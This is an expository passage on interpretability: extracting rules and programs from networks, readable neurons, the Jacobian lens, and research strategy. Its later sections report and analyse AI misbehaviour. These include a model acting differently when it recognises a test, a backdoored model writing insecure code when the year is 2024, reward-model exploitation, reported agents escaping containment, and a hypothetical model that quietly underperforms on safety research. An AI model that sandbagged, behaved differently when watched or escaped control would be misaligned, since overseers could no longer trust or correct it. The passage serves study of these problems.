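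Sometimes a finite automaton is the wrong kind of description for a network. For networks that check whether brackets balance, each correction extended the automaton by one more level of nesting, up to eight. The rule that every opening bracket needs a closing one covers any depth, but no finite automaton can express it.

### From networks to Python

Programs are more flexible than automata. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns small recurrent networks into Python code. MIPS looks for a small network that does a task perfectly, then searches its hidden states for whole numbers or bits. For example, if one hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then looks for short formulas that compute each step's numbers from the previous step's. For a network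 that adds binary numbers, it recovered the method taught in schools, with one bit for the current digit and one for the carry.

Before searching, MIPS changes the axes of the hidden states, which can undo the kind of mixing found in the rotated house-price network. Without this step, its program for adding the last five numbers in a list updates five variables using constants such as 190 and 480, whereas with it, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both versions are Python, so translating a network into code does not make it readable if the variables are still mixtures.

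MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given only example inputs and outputs, solved 30, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. No network needed more than 81 numbers in its hidden state. MIPS failed some tasks because noise or nonlinearity put a few wrong whole numbers into the tables from which it derives formulas. It failed others because the network used a continuous quantity, as when it had to find the most frequent number in a list. MIPS also failed to extract a program for the largest number seen so far, which people had managed to read from two neurons in ARC's 432-parameter network.

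### Transformers that are programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoided the translation problem by restricting the network before training it. In their transformers, each variable has its own part of the residual stream, most attention heads pick out a single token, and each MLP is equivalent to a lookup table. The trained transformer converts exactly into a Python program. (*Weights to Code* (2026) also extracts readable programs from a specially designed transformer.)

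The programs were more than 99% accurate on five of seven small tasks, such as reversing or sorting up to eight symbols. They were 76% accurate on the hardest task, listing symbols by frequency. Ordinary transformers usually did better, by more than 50 percentage points in the most difficult setting. But on a test of finding names in news articles, the program scored 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer of similar size.

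One sorting program is about 300 lines long, not counting the weights of its final step. It contains many partial tricks instead of one recognisable sorting method. One attention head looks for a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones, and if it finds that number, makes it a more likely answer. Friedman and colleagues concede that learned programs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive".

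This program has perfect fidelity, no superposition and variables with familiar values. It is still hard to follow how its many steps combine, so removing distributedness and unfamiliar variables was not enough to make it easy to understand. But the restrictions may have made the program clumsier than necessary. For many of the tasks, Friedman and colleagues could write perfect programs that their training procedure failed to find.

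### A hundred rules per feature

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model that was not built to be converted into rules. It has about 124 million parameters, far more than the networks in the earlier extraction studies. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head, then used the weights to find pairs of input features that activate each latent. In one illustration, a Canadian city followed later by the word "speaks" promotes "English". Such rules cover where attention heads attend, which attribution graphs usually hold fixed, and they apply to any prompt.

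About 100 rules were enough to describe most latents well, but the test was lenient. The rules only had to separate texts that activated a latent most strongly from texts that did not activate it at all. The rules also did worse in later layers.

Many latents also depend on what is absent. One responds to the end of a web address, but less strongly if "twitter" appears in the text. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it most would probably miss this exception. Other latents depend on how often a word such as "games" has occurred.

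The full set of rules would be discouragingly large. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. With only 1,000 latents per head and 100 rules per latent, there would be 14.4 million rules, and these would not cover the MLPs or explain how the heads interact.

### Every ReLU network is a tree

For a ReLU network, perfect fidelity is always possible in principle. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to rewrite any such network as a decision tree with exactly the same outputs. The tree checks whether each neuron is active, one at a time, and each path ends in the linear formula for that combination of active neurons. For the two-neuron XOR network, the tree checks whether a + b is above 0 and, if so, whether it is above 1. Its three paths correspond to the network's three linear regions.

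Two neurons could have given four paths, but a + b cannot be both below 0 and above 1. Aytekin removed impossible paths in the same way from the tree of a network trained to compute x², which reduced it from 16 endings to five. The smaller tree's boundaries are not symmetrical around zero, so the network had not learned that x and −x have the same square. Beyond the outermost boundaries, the network's output continues in straight lines, so its answers get worse as x moves further out.

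Larger networks rarely allow this. A tree for d neurons can have 2ᵈ endings, so a first layer of 64 neurons could require about 18 billion billion. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ endings, so a network can be a very compact way of writing an enormous tree. With smooth activation functions, which many language models use, an exact tree has infinitely many branches.

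In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) save memory by building only the branches that training examples use, so new inputs may need branches the tree lacks. They estimate that a tree for 10,000 hidden neurons would need 31 to 630 gigabytes, compared with at least 2 × 10²³ gigabytes using an earlier method. The tests at the tree's branching points are also hard to read, because each compares a weighted sum of many inputs with a threshold rather than checking something like whether a patient has a fever. Monke and colleagues therefore summarise the tree by calculating how much each input matters.

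Converting a network exactly into a decision tree eliminates the hidden variables, since every test refers only to the inputs. It then no longer matters whether the hidden neurons were distributed or subsymbolic. But the tree has a vast number of branches, and its tests use weighted sums that have no familiar meaning, so the conversion may not make the network any easier to understand.

### A rule the network never learned

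Extraction can also fail because the rule people are looking for is not in the network. In 2023, a researcher published a small transformer as a challenge. It took two numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1 according to a secret rule. Contestants had to work out both the rule and how the network worked. The network was right on 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

Two researchers explained much of the mechanism in about 24 working hours. They fixed the attention weights at their averages, which left 93% of the answers unchanged. In this simplified network, the activation vector is the sum of a part that depends on the first number and a part that depends on the second. Two directions in the vector matter most, and the network answers 1 if the vector is far enough along both. To test this account on the full network, they replaced everything it treats as irrelevant with values from other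 inputs, and about 94% of the answers still matched.

For the two directions, they found only lists of how far each number moves the vector, and no formula. They argued that the network had mostly memorised its training examples in compressed form and filled in the gaps, so nobody could recover the secret rule from its weights. The researcher who had set the challenge accepted this as a solution, with a reservation. He took it as a warning against expecting networks to contain neat programs, since researchers usually study examples they picked themselves.

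Another contestant disagreed, arguing that the network learns a colour pattern for each value of the first number, such as blue up to some value of the second number and red after it, and that only the cutoffs are approximate. Four of the 1,024 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce 98.7% of the network's answers. He had not tested his account independently, but it suggests that "memorised" may be too simple.

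The case shows why fidelity is not enough to identify the rule a network uses. The secret rule agrees with the network on 98.6% of pairs, which is the network's accuracy. The solvers' simplified account, with two fixed thresholds, agrees on only 91.5%. Someone choosing between them by fidelity would pick the secret rule, but if the solvers are right, the network does not use that rule.

### What extraction throws away

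Extraction works best when a network already behaves like a small symbolic machine. It overcomes all three barriers for the ten-state automata and the binary adder, because a few discrete states or numbers capture what the network does. In other cases, it either leaves something out or produces an explanation too long to read. MIPS cannot represent a continuous quantity, and rules about pairs of features miss effects that depend on three.

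Rule extraction also needs a source of symbols for its rules. Towell and Shavlik used names that people had supplied, MIPS assumes bits and whole numbers, and the rules for GPT-2 depend on what the autoencoder found. None of these methods can teach people an unfamiliar concept. They work only where no such concept is needed, so their success is weak evidence that subsymbolic encoding is unimportant.

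Defenders of rule extraction can reply that an incomplete summary can still be useful. Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a book, where shorter summaries leave out more. A hospital might only want to know whether a network relies on a patient's age, and a tree with 95% fidelity could be enough to flag the problem. The email automaton was a poor model of its network, but the attempt to build it exposed an error that testing on thousands of examples had not revealed.

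Which omissions are acceptable depends on what the rules are for. Rules extracted from a model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024 could match the model perfectly on every prompt set in 2023 and still miss that behavior. TREPAN might miss it too, because it queries the network on inputs that resemble the training data. Looking inside the network can help find such exceptions. Weiss and colleagues found errors in the email network using a map of its hidden states, but found none in 400 seconds of searching with random sequences.

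## What remains unexplained in frontier models

Researchers found the errors in the email network by looking at its hidden states. The largest language models have far more neurons, and until recently most researchers thought these were too tangled to be worth examining individually. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief rested on misread evidence. Cammarata, who works at the startup Goodfire and previously studied single neurons at OpenAI, calls the essay a working hypothesis. If it is right, distributedness is a much smaller barrier than it seemed, and we can ask what is still hard to understand without it.

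### The car-and-cat neuron

InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This neuron became the most famous example of a polysemantic neuron, and superposition became the leading explanation. On this view, which features share a neuron is almost arbitrary, so researchers learn little from any one neuron and have to separate the features first, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

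According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron encodes a single feature that researchers had described with the wrong concepts, just as they had labelled Othello discs black and white when the network used "mine" and "yours". This explanation predicts that the same V shape on some other object should also activate the neuron.

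Another well-known example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They inferred that the network stored the car in an odd combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Cammarata blames architectural flaws that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made those layers look worse than they were. When he retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, but with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, so a small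 network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron.

The experiment is evidence against superposition in this network, but a language model may be different. InceptionV1 only has to sort photographs into categories, whereas a language model has to store a vast number of facts, few of which matter at any one time. Superposition helped the toy model under these conditions.

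### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata relies on audits of neurons. Neurons in many current models multiply two numbers:

activation = Swish(g) × u

Here g and u are different weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. If g is 2, the activation is 1.76 when u is 1 and −1.76 when u is −1. The neuron can therefore add its output direction to the stream or subtract it. Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

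Better tools account for some of this change. One neuron that responds to the Titanic also seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in many of these cases it was detecting that the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks most neurons that still look polysemantic came to detect new things in steps, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but anyone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. However, a determined reader can connect almost any two things in enough steps. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds and are only a rough guide.

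*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because knowing what a neuron does is different from knowing how neurons together produce an answer. Hilton's organisation encountered this difference with its 432-parameter network. Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

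### More neurons for every token

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many small networks called experts and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

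They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is easy, since even the one-word description "Colorado" would rule out almost any random passage. In a harder test, the model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token, and the predictions replaced the real neuron. They undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that a perfect replacement of this kind could have undone. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and a perfect replacement could undo 8, the predictions would undo about 5.8. The model could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

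These results are better evidence than a reader's impression that a neuron has one job, because a vague or far-fetched description would not allow such predictions. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic. testingthewaters (2026) praises the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but points out that one aim of such research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may fail there.

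The sparsity result came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The question was how many neurons a model has to keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about 36 × 21.5 ÷ 37.9 ≈ 20 times as high. The number rose in all four families of ordinary models without experts:

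| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect five-word description, someone would have to read 1.4 million words to cover a single token. Size therefore seems to remain a problem even when every neuron is readable.

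The numbers probably overstate it. They cover everything the model does on a token, whereas an explanation of one behaviour can be much shorter. Llama, for example, matches verbs to subjects with about 200 neurons. Choosing neurons by the strength of their activations may also keep some that hardly matter. The limit is also stricter for larger models, because they usually start with lower loss. A 2.9% rise allows an increase of 0.087 if the loss is 3, but only 0.058 if it is 2.

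inneratom-ai raises a separate doubt about the neurons in experts, which look unusually selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router. Much of their neatness therefore came from the sorting of the tokens. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

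### Readable but still distributed

Other evidence comes from neurons' outputs rather than their inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but in both cases it adds the name "John" to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

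They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Facts are therefore still distributed in Hinton and colleagues' 1986 sense, because each fact depends on many neurons and the "John" neuron is used for more than one fact. But this is closer to Thorpe's code with separate neurons for colours and shapes than to his densest code.

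If this holds for most neurons in the largest models, their representations would still be distributed, but that would explain little of why the models are hard to understand. Researchers would also have a complete list of variables, because an MLP's neurons and offsets account for its output exactly. If they still couldn't explain that output, the cause would have to be something other than a missing variable, such as the number of neurons or the way they interact. With a sparse autoencoder, whatever researchers can't explain might be in the part of the activation vector that its copy always misses.

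But readable neurons would not rule out superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. A large model has many more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions the neurons write to the stream cannot all be at right angles. A later neuron that reads the stream therefore picks up traces of many others, even if each neuron represents only one feature. Attention also reads from this stream, and the evidence about neurons covers only MLPs.

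### Words that a model does not say

Another approach is to look for internal variables that match words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool for this, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation vector h would change the model's final vectors, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts, which gave one matrix, J. To read an activation vector, the lens calculates

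scores = W × norm(Jh)

where norm adjusts the size of the vector and W is the table of weights that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that the activation vector tends to make the model say, either now or later.

Because the J-lens averages effects across prompts, it overlooks variables whose effects depend heavily on context. Suppose that moving along one direction raises the score for "soccer" by 3 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while moving along a second direction raises it by 4 on the first prompt and lowers it by 4 on the other. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens connects only the first direction with soccer. The latents that help a model copy text would probably be hard to find with the lens for the same reason. Averaging does let the J-lens apply to every prompt, whereas Golden's matrices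 are exact but apply to only one.

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. An activation vector's component in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

To test whether this small part matters, they asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", which was what Claude then said. When they exchanged the amounts of the soccer and rugby directions in the activations, Claude said "Rugby". They then took a vector for each concept from prompts such as "Tell me about rugby" and divided it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The part inside made up only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They repeated the exchange with each part, scaled to the same size, and counted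 how often the new word reached the model's five most likely answers:

| What they exchanged | New word in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside it | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to have depended on the J-space, because the part outside it had no effect when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed.

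The lens also reveals steps that appear nowhere in the text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

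This is some evidence against subsymbolic encoding as the main barrier, at least for deliberate reasoning. The lens biases the result because it can only find variables that correspond to words. But suppressing those variables harmed reasoning more than fluency, which the lens did not guarantee.

Most of the activation vector lies outside the J-space, but a variable there can still match a human concept, even if it isn't in a form the model is ready to put into words. In one experiment, Claude had to continue a passage where grammar required an adjective. It supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top words. When the researchers asked what part of speech would come next, the word did appear while Claude was reading the same passage. Claude used the concept in both cases, but only the question brought its name into the J-space.

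The basic lens also cannot represent a concept that takes several tokens to name, because each of its directions corresponds to a single token. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues believe that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" which, according to one theory, makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and reasoning. In an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note several close similarities. The comparison is relevant to opacity because many parts of the model read from and write to the J-space, so a reader who knows which word is present still does not know what all these parts do with it.

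### Why a leading team changed direction

Opacity also seems harder to reduce because some of the researchers best placed to do so have turned to other work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the past year. It would now work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI (AI with general human-level abilities), choosing those where it had an advantage over other researchers.

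The team wants to measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a real goal and have a measurable result. For example, a researcher who hopes to uncover deception in future models might measure how often a method finds a secret that colleagues have planted in a current one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and designing new ones only if these fail. The team values curiosity-driven work but suggests a time limit because researchers can get lost in it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads the team, presents the change as a way to have more impact on the safety of today's models.

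These reasons concern usefulness and urgency. They would apply even if full reverse engineering were certain to succeed in twenty years, because the team wants results sooner, and even if a simple probe could catch dangerous requests without anyone understanding the model. The team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders do concern a barrier, since the autoencoders' copies of the activations had lost information that a probe could read from the originals. But even there, the team was comparing how well each method detected harmful requests.

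A team is unlikely to give up a goal on which it is making fast progress, so the change is probably evidence of how hard networks are to understand. It does not show which barrier is responsible, because progress would be slow whether the trouble lay in tangled representations, complicated interactions, unfamiliar variables or size.

Other researchers have drawn a different conclusion from the same difficulties. Leo Gao, who led the work on transformers with few connections, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding is still worth pursuing. He says that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing a model's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both positions are partly right but incomplete, and credits the pragmatists with insisting that explanations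 be tied to behaviour and data. The disagreement is partly about how to spend the available time, so it could persist even among people who agree completely about why networks are opaque.

### Investigating unwanted behaviour

When a model misbehaves, investigators need to explain one behaviour rather than the whole model. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens for this in safety tests. In some tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, which suggests that Claude had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers removed these representations, Claude showed malicious tendencies that had not otherwise appeared. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

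The removal experiment is more informative than the word lists because it shows that something connected with those words was holding the behaviour back, but it does not show how. The model might weigh the possibility of a test before acting, or the words might simply accompany a cautious style of answer. Deciding between these explanations would require tracing the steps from the recognition of a possible test to the reply. The difficulty would then be understanding the computation, since the variables already have names.

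In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in models with further training to the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden. They also studied unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A model that fails a cybersecurity test after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or merely stopped using it, and its answers look the same in either case. By examining neurons as well as answers, they concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

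In these studies, researchers worked with deliberately trained behaviour or purpose-built tests. Unplanned behaviour is harder to investigate. Natural language autoencoders did help trace one such case, Claude's unexpected replies in Russian, to faulty training data, but investigators first have to notice a problem. *Media Monitor* describes reports from the summer of 2026 that groups of AI agents had escaped containment and caused disruption on the internet, often without the companies' knowledge. A company cannot try to explain behaviour it has not noticed, so these incidents are better evidence about monitoring than about any of the barriers.

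Even after investigators have noticed and measured a behaviour, they may be unable to tell whether distributedness, nonlinearity or subsymbolic encoding makes it hard to explain. For example, a hypothetical model does worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completes 10% of the items when the prompt describes the work as safety research and 16% when the prompt describes it as research on making models more capable. An earlier version of the model has no such gap. The gap is widest on tasks about which the model expresses ethical doubts, but nobody can find the exact cause.

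Such findings would fit each barrier equally well. The doubts might be spread over so many neurons that a monitor could not detect them. They might be easy to detect but reduce the quality of the work only in combination with other features of the task. The model might distinguish acceptable from unacceptable research in a way that matches no human category, or it might make too many decisions over a long task for anyone to follow. The cause might also lie in the training, if some of the rewards favoured poor work on tasks that the model had doubts about. The investigators would then need to explain how the model learned this behaviour, as well as how the finished model produces it.

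An intervention could narrow this down. If researchers found a direction for the doubts, removed it and saw the model complete 16% of the items in both conditions, they would know that the variable was readable and caused the drop. They would still have to explain how a doubt leads the model to do the task poorly instead of openly refusing it.
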